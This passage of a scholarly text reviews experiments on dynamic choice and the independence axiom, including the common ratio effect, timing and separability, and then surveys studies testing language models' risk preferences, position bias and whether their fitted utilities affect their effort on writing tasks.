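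Savage revised his answers to Allais's problems once he saw the conflict, and experimenters can check whether other people do the same. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked subjects, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, including independence. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and when a choice conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and changed their choices to do so.

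These people evidently regarded their first choices as mistakes. That doesn't make the choices random, because a person can make the same mistake every time, for example by always ignoring the difference between 20% and 25%. It also doesn't show that independence is a requirement of reason. A general rule can sound attractive to someone who hasn't thought about the cases where it is controversial, and subjects who have just been shown a conflict in their choices may suspect that the experimenter wants them to remove it. In an earlier experiment, published in 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against independence, and most of those who had violated it stuck with their choices.

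Someone who wants to satisfy independence also has to decide which choice to change. In the common ratio problems, taking the safer option both times implies that u(3000) is at least 0.8, and taking the riskier option both times implies that it is at most 0.8. Either revision satisfies the axiom, so a person who was unsure how much the money was worth may be forming a preference rather than discovering one they already had.

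## Experiments that change when the decision is made

To find out which principle people break when they take the safer option in one common ratio problem and the riskier option in the other, experimenters keep the prizes and odds fixed and compare choices across the five forms of the problem. In (a) people simply choose, in (b) they choose after surviving a chance event, in (c) they commit themselves before it, in (d) they choose between compound lotteries, and in (e) they choose between one-stage lotteries. If the share of people taking the safer option changes between two neighbouring forms, at least some people violate the principle that links those forms.

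### The isolation effect

Kahneman and Tversky included an early test of this kind in their 1979 paper. They described a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no winnings. Before the game started, players had to choose between a sure 3000 and an 80% chance of 4000 in case they reached the second stage, which makes this form (c).

Of the 141 people who answered form (c), 78% chose the 3000. This is close to the 80% who took the sure 3000 in form (a) and well above the 35% who took the 25% chance of 3000 in form (e), even though (c) and (e) offer the same final odds. Most people chose as if they had already passed the first stage. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect. They proposed that people simplify a choice by ignoring whatever the options share, so their preferences can depend on how a gamble is divided into stages.

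This counts against the view that people violate independence because they reject the reasoning behind it. Savage and Raiffa both recommended ignoring what the options share, and most of these people did so when the shared 75% chance was a separate stage. They failed to do so in (e), where the experimenter had already multiplied the probabilities together, leaving no separate stage to ignore.

So people seem to violate reduction or frame independence, the two principles that connect (c) and (e). The agents in Segal's theory, who work backwards through a gamble, would answer this way because they don't accept reduction. Machina's agent, by contrast, judges the whole tree from the start, so it should take the gamble in (c) as it does in (e). However, the questions were hypothetical, and the description of the game may have led people to think of the 3000 as certain.

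### One real choice per person

Paying for one task drawn at random causes a special problem in these experiments because people have to answer each question before they know whether it will count. Someone who seems to be in form (a) is therefore committing to a choice before a chance event, as in form (c), so this payment method can't cleanly test whether people choose the same way in both forms. Ruiz Martos, in *Random Lottery Incentive Mechanism in Dynamic Choice Experiments*, credits this argument to the 1998 paper by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden. In practice, the argument implies that each person should make only one choice.

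Cubitt and colleagues followed that rule in 1998. Each subject faced one task for real money, and the experimenters compared the choices of different groups. They found a violation of timing independence, the principle that people make the same choice whether they choose after the chance event, as in (b), or commit before it, as in (c).

This finding is hard to reconcile with the isolation effect. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents treated (c) like (a), so their choices changed after (c), whereas in the 1998 experiment choices changed before it. In a note to their 2010 paper, Cubitt and colleagues describe the evidence for a common ratio effect in their 1998 experiment as relatively weak. If choices differ only a little between (a) and (e), it is hard to tell where they changed. Testing the four links separately at the usual 5% level also gives up to an 18% chance of finding at least one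 violation even if people respect all four.

If the violation is real, several of the explanations in earlier sections can't account for it. The chance events happen in the same order and at the same times in (b) and (c), and only the timing of the decision differs. A taste for early or late news therefore gives no reason to choose differently, and the Kreps-Porteus model predicts the same choice in both. An induced preference can't explain the difference either, because subjects had no other decision to make before the draw.

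A simpler explanation is that people prefer the gamble while elimination is still likely, then prefer the sure money once they have survived. The trader with the winning ticket relies on this change of mind. But each person in the experiment chose only once, so nobody abandoned a plan.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *Dynamic decision-making under uncertainty*, tried to reproduce the hope, fear and thrill of real gambling, which they thought earlier experiments had failed to do. They used accumulator gambles, in which a player builds up winnings over a series of risks. The results again conflicted with the standard theory of choice over time, but also cast doubt on how general the earlier effects were.

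### What people will bid to face a problem

Hey and Paradiso gave 40 students at the University of York three sets of problems and asked how much they would pay to play each version. In the first set, the player has a 30% chance of surviving, and then gets either £4 for sure or an 80% chance of £12. In one version the player chooses after surviving, as in form (b), and in another the player commits in advance, as in form (c). In the third, static version, which is closest to form (d), the player chooses at the outset between the two lotteries that these plans lead to.

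Students watched a counter rise from zero and pressed a key when it reached the most they would pay to play a game. After nine such auctions, the experimenters picked one at random, and its highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and played the game. Charging the second-highest bid removes the usual reason to bid less than a game is worth.

| Chance of surviving, and the options after it | Choose after surviving | Commit in advance | Static version | Expected winnings from the better plan |
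|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%: £4, or an 80% chance of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 | £2.88 |
| 60%: £4, or an 80% chance of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 | £3.36 |
| 30%: £4, or a 20% chance of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 | £2.40 |

In every set, the average bid was far lower when players had to commit in advance. But a bid measures how much a person values facing a problem, while the 1998 experiment recorded what people chose in it. A student who bids less for the version with commitment might still choose the 80% chance of £12 in all three versions, as Hey and Paradiso note. Their result therefore does not confirm the earlier one, but both are evidence that people care when they make the decision.

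They suggest that people dislike committing because they don't know what they will want later, or because they like to put decisions off. Either reason should also lower bids for the static version, where people choose just as early, but those bids were close to the bids for choosing later. Perhaps people mind losing a choice only when the tree shows them where they could have made it.

The sample size is also unclear. If 40 students each bid on all three problems in a set, there should be 120 bids per set. But the reported tests have 57 degrees of freedom within groups, which implies only 60 bids, or 20 per problem. Recalculating one of the tests from the published means and standard deviations gives the reported result with 20 bids per problem, not 40. The tests also treat the bids for the three problems as coming from different people.

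Although there were only 20 bids per problem, the drop for commitment is too large to dismiss as chance. The evidence that people valued choosing later and the static version about equally is much weaker. In the first set, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 62 pence in favour of the static version to £1.80 in favour of choosing later.

The size of the bids is another reason for caution. In the third set, students offered an average of £7.77 to play a game with expected winnings of at most £2.40. Unless they were very fond of risk, some must have been bidding for the fun of taking part or of winning the auction.

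### Does surviving a risk change the choice?

The 2010 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues focused on separability, which links (a) and (b). Machina's view implies that people with common ratio preferences will gamble more often after surviving an earlier risk. Post and colleagues' analysis of the television game show *Deal or No Deal* is consistent with this prediction. In their model, people compare prizes with what they expected at the start, and adjust those expectations too slowly as the game goes on.

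Psychologists who study mood suggest the opposite, that people who have just been lucky often become more cautious about serious risks. We can't tell from the game show which view is right, because lucky and unlucky contestants go on to face different prizes and offers.

In the experiment, 377 people, mostly students at the University of Nottingham, chose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which ended the task with nothing. A third first had to pick six of eight squares, one after another, only one of which was a losing square. The second and third groups had the same 25% chance of avoiding the losing squares, but the third faced six risks instead of one.

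| Earlier risks | People who took part | People who reached the choice | Took the £8 | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| One | 162 | 50 | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Six | 167 | 46 | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The differences could easily be due to chance (χ² = 0.67, p ≈ 0.72). Survivors gambled slightly less often than people who had faced no risk, contrary to Machina's prediction. Those who had survived six risks gambled slightly more often than those who had survived one, contrary to the prediction about mood.

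A result like this is informative only if the experiment could have detected a real effect. The same people also answered hypothetical common ratio problems. When the safer option was certain, about 54% chose the riskier one in one pair of problems and 53% in the other. When the experimenters scaled both chances down, 88% chose the riskier option in each pair. If everyone behaved like Machina's agent, surviving a 75% risk of elimination should raise the share who gamble by roughly 34 percentage points.

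With 48 people in the group without a risk and 96 survivors in the other two combined, the experiment was almost certain to detect a rise of that size. It had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 23 points and about a 25% chance of detecting a rise of 11. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 11, so Machina's account could describe at most about a third of these people.

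The even split could mean that people chose at random or that opposite effects cancelled out. The hypothetical answers count against random choice, because random choosers would not move from 54% to 88%. That shift is also a problem for the idea that noise produces the common ratio effect. Logistic errors bring each person's chance of gambling closer to one half when the stakes shrink, so even in a mixed population they could raise the share who gamble from 54% to about 77% at most.

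To check for effects that cancelled each other out, the experimenters asked people to explain their choices. Only 4 of the 144 who had made a choice mentioned the past. One wrote, "I was lucky enough to make the choice". People's explanations don't always reveal what influenced them, but a strong attachment to past risks would probably have come up more often.

### What elimination would have paid

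In these experiments, people who were eliminated always got nothing, so reaching the choice was good luck. In Raiffa's urn, the prize for elimination could also be 1 million, in which case reaching the choice may be bad luck. Machina's agent cares about that prize, so an experiment that never varies it can miss some of the behaviour he had in mind.

Ruiz Martos (2017), in *Individual Dynamic Choice Behaviour and the Common Consequence Effect*, varied what people would have received if they had not reached the choice. Reduction held throughout, but dynamic consistency and separability both failed, and the failures were related to this forgone outcome. This is much better evidence for Machina than the Nottingham result, but it is not conclusive, because someone who has just missed out on a large sum may gamble out of disappointment rather than from a settled view that past risks should count.

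The result also conflicts with the isolation effect on whether people reduce compound lotteries. This may be because people can easily ignore a first stage in which every loser gets nothing, but find it much harder to ignore a large prize they might have had.

Hopfensitz and van Winden (2008), in *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions*, found that past risks matter even when elimination always means losing everything. They asked participants to divide real money between a safe and a risky project. In three versions, participants also faced a risk of losing everything whatever they chose. The versions differed in when participants learned whether they had escaped this risk: before investing, after investing but before the project's result, or after that result. A fourth group faced no such risk.

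Hopfensitz and van Winden report that investments were roughly the same in all three versions, which supports timing independence. But people who faced the extra risk behaved differently from those who didn't, which violates the isolation effect. These findings suggest that the change occurred at separability, between (a) and (b), which is almost the reverse of what the 1998 and 2010 experiments found.

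In *Global Risk, Investment and Emotions*, Bosman and van Winden (2010) found that a risk of losing everything can reduce the amount people put into the risky project. Expected utility theory can't explain this, because the extra risk shrinks the differences in expected utility between all possible investments by the same proportion, so the best investment stays the best. The main rival theories can't explain it either, so Bosman and van Winden attribute the effect to emotions. Machina's theory predicts the opposite, since the extra risk should make people bolder.

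These results may conflict less than they seem to. The Nottingham survivors gambled a little less often than people without an earlier risk, and the confidence interval includes a fall of more than 20 percentage points. People dividing a sum of money can express a small change in caution by slightly adjusting the amount they risk, while people choosing between £8 and a gamble may make the same choice despite that change. Hopfensitz and van Winden also found clear differences in what people felt, even where they invested similar amounts, and suggest that emotions may explain why earlier experiments disagreed.

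### Watching the same person in several forms

When each person makes only one choice, roughly equal shares in (a) and (b) could mean that nobody would change their choice, or that many people would change in opposite directions. *When Allais meets Ulysses* addressed this by giving each subject several forms of the problem, with different probabilities and prizes. It reports that the probabilities affected violations of reduction and dynamic consistency, while prize size affected violations of separability. More than a quarter of the subjects satisfied independence but violated two of the three dynamic principles.

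There are only two options, so every violation is a switch from one to the other. Someone who satisfies independence makes the same choice at both ends of the chain, so the number of switches in between must be even. They therefore violate either none of the three principles or exactly two.

Ordinary errors would produce many such people. Suppose everyone has a stable preference but picks the wrong option 13% of the time in each of the four forms. About 20% of people would then choose the same option in the first and last forms but a different one in at least one of the middle forms. If the error rate were 20%, about 27% would. So the finding doesn't establish that a quarter of people have coherent preferences between lotteries and incoherent ones over time.

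Experimenters also need a way to find out what a person planned, because a plan exists only in the person's mind, as Etchart-Vincent (2002) points out in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*. They usually have people commit to a choice in advance and treat that choice as the plan. The bids in York suggest that this method may misidentify the plan, because people who dislike committing may commit to something other than what they would have planned freely.

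In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito used valuations as well as choices to work out how people deal with their own inconsistency. Very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and a trader could charge the naive ones twice for the same ticket.

If so many people are resolute, we would expect more of the Nottingham survivors to have gambled. A resolute person who prefers a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8 should plan to gamble and then do so. One explanation is that the experimenters never asked people for a plan before the draw, so they may not have had one to follow.

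### Bets with unknown odds

These experiments all used lotteries with known probabilities. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, ran a similar test with unknown ones. They first offered 157 people in Rotterdam a bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 33 red cards and 67 blue or yellow ones. Only one other participant knew how many were blue and how many yellow. People who dislike unknown odds tend to bet on red, and when they can bet on two colours, they prefer blue and yellow together. By this test, 51 people were ambiguity-averse and 66 were neutral.

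A second bag held 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even, with the same mix of colours in each half. People chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. They could avoid the unknown odds entirely by choosing blue for odd and yellow for even. This won with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, because any shortage of blue cards in the odd half meant an equal surplus of yellow cards in the even half. Choosing red for both won with 66.

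The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even and let people choose again. If the card was odd, someone with the blue and yellow combination held a bet on blue alone, with unknown odds. An ambiguity-averse person who considers only what can still happen will switch to red, while one who keeps to the original choice will stay with blue.

Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who started with such a combination, 17 switched to red and 4 kept their original colour. Among all ambiguity-averse people, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability.

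The group also included 19 people who violated neither, which should be almost impossible for someone who is ambiguity-averse and prefers better odds. But 18 of them had chosen red for both odd and even, giving up one winning card in 200, or about 5 cents of expected winnings. If we don't count such choices as evidence of dynamic consistency, only 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse group satisfied it. In a 2012 experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, where people only imagined receiving the information, the figure was 14.5%.

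These results suggest that people who dislike unknown odds usually judge each choice afresh. They don't show that a trader could exploit such people in the way Gustafsson requires, because the subjects didn't know when they first chose that they would choose again. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that their design therefore can't distinguish naive people from resolute or sophisticated ones.

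### Which explanations gain support

Machina's view describes people's behaviour poorly when those who are eliminated win nothing. Most people who violate independence in the usual problems don't seem to treat a risk they have survived as a reason to gamble. His defence of preferences without independence may still be right, since it concerns what a person could reasonably do, but few of the Nottingham students seem to have done it.

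If separability holds, the violation must occur somewhere between (b) and (e). Where it occurs matters because someone who violates only reduction can still carry out every plan and pay the trader nothing, while someone who violates timing independence may abandon a plan, which is the behaviour that defenders of independence call incoherent. The 1979 answers point to a violation of reduction or frame independence, while the 1998 choices point to a violation of timing independence. The 1998 experiment had the better design, with real money and only one choice per person, and the Rotterdam results lend it some support. There is therefore some evidence for the charge of incoherence, but the common ratio effect was weak in 1998, so it would be unwise to rely on that experiment alone.

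The conflicting results are also a problem for any theory in which each person has one stable way of evaluating decision trees. Which principle fails seems to vary with how the problem is described, the elimination prize and the kind of answer people give. One would expect this if people partly construct their preferences in response to the question. Random errors alone explain it much less well, given how far the Nottingham students' hypothetical choices shifted.

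A decisive experiment would need to test all five forms at once, with real money and prizes that reliably produce a strong common ratio effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change between neighbouring forms, it would need about 170 choices in each. Only a quarter of the participants in form (b) reach the choice, so about 680 people would have to start in that form. The whole experiment would need around 1,360 people, and several times that if it also varied the elimination prize.

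Even then, it would only compare groups. To detect individuals changing their minds, experimenters could tell people about the later choice, ask for a non-binding plan, and see what they choose if they reach that point. People who have stated a plan may feel obliged to keep to it, so another group would have to face the same choice without being asked for a plan. Repeating the task would help separate changes of mind from errors, but paying for one repetition at random would bring back the problem that single-choice designs avoid. Running each repetition on a different day and paying for all of them might be the best compromise, if the sums were small enough that earlier winnings hardly affected later choices.

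## What tests of language models on lotteries have found

It is hard to observe one person in several forms of the same problem, because people remember earlier questions, get tired and expect payment. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid most of these difficulties. A researcher can open a new session for each question, so the model has no record of its earlier answers and can't treat the whole experiment as one large gamble, as Holt worried people might. However, nobody pays the model, and its training data may include descriptions of the experiment.

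### Four axioms and an instruction

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Some of these models can "think", which means that they write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests worked as follows:

| Axiom | What the model answers | What counts against it |
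|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same choice twice, with the options in both orders | Declining to compare them, or switching when the order changes |
| Transitivity | All three pairs among three options | Choosing in a circle |
| Continuity | $20 for sure, or a chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with the chance rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 | Switching more than once |
| Independence | A choice between two lotteries, then between mixtures of each with a third | Changing its choice after the mixing |

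Random choices would pass about half of the completeness and independence tests and three quarters of the transitivity tests. Thinking models scored consistently higher than the others. Tak and colleagues conclude that non-thinking models often fail even the basic requirements of rationality.

However, these scores are weak evidence about independence. In the published example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise either way. Before the mixing, the choice is between a certain $30 and a certain $20. Anyone who prefers more money takes the first option both times. That includes the agent that gives "nothing" double weight and the cautious agent in Buchak's theory, both of which violate independence in the common ratio problems.

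Kahneman and Tversky's numbers would make a harder test, because the safer option is more likely to pay and the riskier one pays more. But the prompts for continuity and independence also tell the model to maximise its monetary gain. If the model takes this to mean average winnings, the riskier option is better in both common ratio problems (3200 against 3000, then 800 against 750). Choosing it both times would then show only that the model can follow an instruction and calculate an average.

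An agent can also pass the continuity test while violating continuity. For example, an agent that refuses any risk of ending up with $10 takes the sure $20 until the chance of $30 reaches 100%. It passes because it switches exactly once, but no chance short of certainty makes the two options equally good for it.

### When nobody sets the goal

Tak and colleagues left out the instruction in their other tasks. In one, the model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was up to 15% higher or lower. With thinking switched on, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff. The utility function fitted to its choices was nearly a straight line, and it weighted probabilities almost as stated. The choices of models that answered without thinking often depended little on the average payoff.

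An agent that maximises average winnings can't show the common ratio effect. It chooses an 80% chance of 4000 over a sure 3000, and a 20% chance of 4000 over a 25% chance of 3000, since the gamble on 4000 has the higher average both times. It satisfies independence where many people don't, but only because it gives certainty no extra weight.

The models also differed from people in ways that look less coherent. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it, but all the models tested did the reverse. For small items such as mugs and notebooks, Qwen3-4B named an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. A trader who could act on both prices would buy an item from the model and sell it back for $2.72 more, which is a money pump that doesn't involve a lottery. The model named the prices in separate questions and never traded, so it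 might have detected the loss in a real sequence of trades. Tak and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful leads them to name a fair price instead of looking after their own interests.

The measured attitude to risk also depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it stopped gambling almost entirely, even when they specified mild fear. They could also induce fear by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which made it more cautious by degrees. Both methods slightly lowered its scores on the axioms.

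### A preference in the next token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model calculates a score for every token that could come next, and the probability of each token is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made models answer with a single letter, A or B. The difference between the two letters' scores, divided by T, corresponds to k·d in the logistic choice rule, which is the advantage of one option multiplied by the agent's reliability.

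Researchers studying people have to estimate that quantity from many choices, but they can read it from a single answer by an open-weight model, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven open-weight models. For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they relied mostly on asking each question 20 to 50 times.

The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the return varies. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the formula

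value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

If the utility of a return x is x − βx², the expected utility is the average of x minus β times the average of x². When β is zero, only the average return matters, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011.

The difference is large enough to change decisions. For example, if one portfolio has an 8% return and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has a 12% return and a standard deviation of 35%, the second is better when β is below 0.0044. Based on the fitted values, and ignoring the order of the options, Qwen3 14B would choose the second portfolio about 65% of the time and Ministral 3, a model from the French company Mistral, about 35%.

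This caution is compatible with the near-indifference to risk that Tak and colleagues found, because an expected utility maximiser can be nearly neutral about risking $20 and cautious about risking a year's savings. The word "portfolio" may also prompt a model to answer as a financial adviser would. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3 8B remained risk-averse about portfolios when Buchanan and Foster asked it to reason first.

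Buchanan and Foster ran six checks of coherence. Every model gave the better portfolio a higher probability whenever one had both a higher return and less risk. The continuity scores were also perfect. The other results were more mixed, as these six models show (1 is a perfect score):

| Model | Treats two identical portfolios alike | Transitivity | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
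| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |

The last column measures how much adding a portfolio clearly worse than both A and B changes the odds of choosing A over B. A score of 0.122 means the odds change by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 means they change by about 17%.

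Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite the name, it is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries and not adding options to a menu. An agent can have one without the other. Suppose an agent values each option at its average payoff minus 15% of its standard deviation, and chooses by the logistic rule. It would pass all six checks, but it shows the common ratio effect:

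- 3000 for sure: 3000
- 80% chance of 4000: 3200 − 240 = 2960
- 25% chance of 3000: 750 − 195 = 555
- 20% chance of 4000: 800 − 240 = 560

Buchanan and Foster's formula assumes expected utility, so the only evidence for that assumption is how well the formula fits. For the open-weight models, it explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps across the pairs that the researchers had selected for estimation, but only 48% to 71% across pairs drawn at random. The models may well have orderly preferences over portfolios, but these results don't show that the preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

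### Order and wording

The near-zero scores for identical portfolios come from a preference for one position on the list. This preference is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can also decide choices between different ones. Qwen3 14B adds an average of 1.38 to the score of the first option. In the example above, this raises its probability of choosing the riskier portfolio to about 88% if that portfolio is listed first and lowers it to about 32% if it is listed second.

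Buchanan and Foster counted how often the open-weight models picked the same position after the two options swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both risk and return. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off between the two, and in 42% of those where the portfolios were about equally good by the fitted formula. An unambiguous question, like the published example of Tak and colleagues' independence test, will therefore make a model look much steadier than it is.

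The order in which options appear can also produce what looks like an attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues found that one version of Olmo 3, when choosing between bets on an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, mostly followed the order in which the urns appeared. This made it seem indifferent between them, whereas most of the other models nearly always chose the known odds.

Rewording the question affected some models much more than others. Buchanan and Foster tried a version in ordinary sentences, one in a compact layout and one with neutral synonyms. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.0091 with ordinary sentences, 0.0002 with the compact layout and 0.0058 with synonyms, so the formula implies that this model would favour the riskier of the two example portfolios with the compact layout and the safer one with the other two versions.

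Researchers can average over both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did, to better estimate what the model would choose without the bias. But someone using the model for an actual investment will probably ask in only one order.

Asking for reasoning didn't solve the problem either. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain themselves before answering, the position bias became stronger, even relative to the weight the models gave to returns. Tak and colleagues found that thinking made answers more consistent, but some of their questions stated a goal, so a model can calculate the answer. When the choice depends on taste, a model may instead produce reasons for the option it already favours.

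Training worked better. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios it hadn't seen in training. The differences from the targets are small, but they fall outside the reported margins of error, although the paper claims they fall within them. The training also nearly eliminated the model's preference for one position. So a developer can train a model to have a fairly stable attitude to risk, at least for this kind of question.

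Even an unbiased model will make logistic errors if it samples its answers from its token probabilities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that such errors bias the usual comparison of two choices against expected utility. With open-weight models, researchers could avoid this bias by posing both common ratio problems and directly comparing the gap between the options' scores in each, averaged over orders and wordings. If the scores follow expected utility on a constant scale, dividing the chances of winning by four should shrink the gap to a quarter and leave the same option ahead.

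### A score for following expected utility

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how coherent an agent is rather than classifying it as coherent or incoherent. The measure works like k in the logistic rule, so a higher score means the agent more reliably takes the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner argues that real agents satisfy the axioms only approximately, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close they come.

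Citing Levi's account of Allais's choices, Helzner also points out that a violation doesn't show which assumption failed. If a language model made those choices, we couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it was averse to risk in a way that expected utility theory rules out or assigned no settled value to the money.

Helzner tried out the measure on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using problems about insurance claims and about bets on urns with partly unknown odds. Each model first wrote a short assessment of every claim or bet, then chose from menus of two to four of them. Each of about 100 menus appeared in three orders, which gave 300 choices at each of five temperatures.

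GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely as the temperature rose. On the urns, its score for how closely it did so fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. If two options differ by 0.02 in expected utility on the study's scale, that drop lowers the chance of picking the better one from about 90% to 74%.

Claude showed no clear trend, but temperature may still affect it. On the insurance claims, the study could reliably detect only falls of about 36 points or more per unit of temperature. GPT-4o's fall on the same task was about 25 points, so the study could have missed an equally large fall in Claude.

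A high score doesn't show that an agent satisfies the axioms either, because the method estimates the agent's beliefs from the same choices. Suppose an agent avoids unknown odds on principle, which expected utility theory doesn't allow. The method can describe this agent as an expected utility maximiser who expects bad luck from urns with unknown odds, and give it a high score. Helzner says that the study can't separate an attitude to unknown odds from distorted beliefs or from noise.

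None of these three studies varies when the model decides. In their independence test, Tak and colleagues compare a choice with its mixed version. These two correspond to forms (a) and (e) of the common ratio problem, and the test skips the forms in between. Helzner's models write their assessments first, but no chance event happens before they choose. Even if a model violated independence in a test like these, we wouldn't know whether it would abandon a plan, and so whether a trader could charge it twice for the same ticket.

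### Famous problems and imaginary prizes

The choice problems devised by Allais and by Kahneman and Tversky appear in many textbooks, usually with an explanation of what most people choose and what expected utility theory recommends. A model trained on such texts could recite either the usual human answers or the recommended ones from memory. Either way, its answers would be a poor guide to how it chooses when the prizes and odds are unfamiliar.

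*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests models on Bernoulli's coin game, which has an infinite average payoff. A model that offers only a modest sum to play, as people do, may be weighing the risk or just giving a humanlike answer. To tell which, the paper changes the structure of the game and checks whether the model's bids still make sense. If the game stopped after ten throws and paid nothing when none landed heads, for example, the average payoff would be only 10 dollars. A model that still offered 20 would probably not have worked out what the new game was worth.

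Another difficulty is that the model will never receive the prizes. Tak and colleagues print what Qwen3-8B wrote before choosing between $20 and $30. The text included a statement that it couldn't receive money, speculation about what the user was testing, and the conclusion that "Indifferent" was probably the correct answer. The model then answered $30. This counts as a sensible choice, but it is hard to say what preference it reveals.

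Human subjects also answer hypothetical questions, but they know what money is for, and researchers can check their answers with real payments. The closest equivalent for a model is to test whether the outcomes it chooses affect its other behavior.

### Rankings that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran such a test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They started from the method in *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and co-authors, in which a model chooses repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and researchers fit the utilities that best predict its choices. The method assumes that each outcome has an average utility, that a random error is added each time the model considers it, and that the model picks the outcome with the higher resulting value. Zhou and Ackerman summarise the earlier work as finding that these choices form coherent rankings, which differ from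 model to model and often include preferences developers didn't intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. This is a safety concern if models act on the rankings.

Zhou and Ackerman measured the preferences of seven models in four domains. In three, the outcomes were lives saved among followers of different religions, people of different countries or animals of different species. In the fourth, the outcomes were political policies. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain, compared with 50% for guessing.

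This is good evidence that the models rank these outcomes consistently. If they often chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of numbers could predict their choices so well. The result supports transitivity, but it doesn't test independence, because every outcome was certain and there were no lotteries to mix.

The numbers also differ from von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in that their spacing depends on how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another. A model that always picks $21 over $20 and always picks $1000 over $20 is equally reliable in both choices. Only its choices between gambles would show that the second difference in utility is larger.

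Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings affect behaviour by giving the models four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models, which couldn't see the promised outcome, judged which text was better.

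The researchers made 8,400 such comparisons. They also compared prompts that differed in other ways:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no sponsor | 40.5% |

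The first result is indistinguishable from an even split (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task, but the plea for effort did in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. So the models could write better than they normally did, and the judges could detect the improvement. The result for harmful causes suggests that the models also responded to what the sponsor would fund.

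The study can't rule out small effects in particular models. Each combination of model and task had at most 300 comparisons, and after correcting for tests of 28 combinations, a win rate below about 59% couldn't be distinguished from chance. But an average advantage of more than about four percentage points across all models and tasks is unlikely.

The high-ranked outcomes didn't produce better work than offering no outcome at all. This counts against the explanation that the models did their best in both versions because even the low-ranked outcomes mostly involved saving lives. But the models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may not have expected extra effort to affect who won. A person with those doubts might not try harder either, however much they cared about the outcome.

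Economists in the revealed preference tradition treat preference as choice, and on that view these models have preferences over outcomes that don't extend to effort. The results are more damaging if a preference is a judgment that is supposed to explain what an agent does, because the judgment explains only the answers used to measure it. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which measured preferences matched a model's advice on donations and its refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks. Fitted utilities may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a model will recommend or decline to do, but a poor guide to how hard it will work for an outcome.

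## Judging the coherence of an AI agent that acts over time

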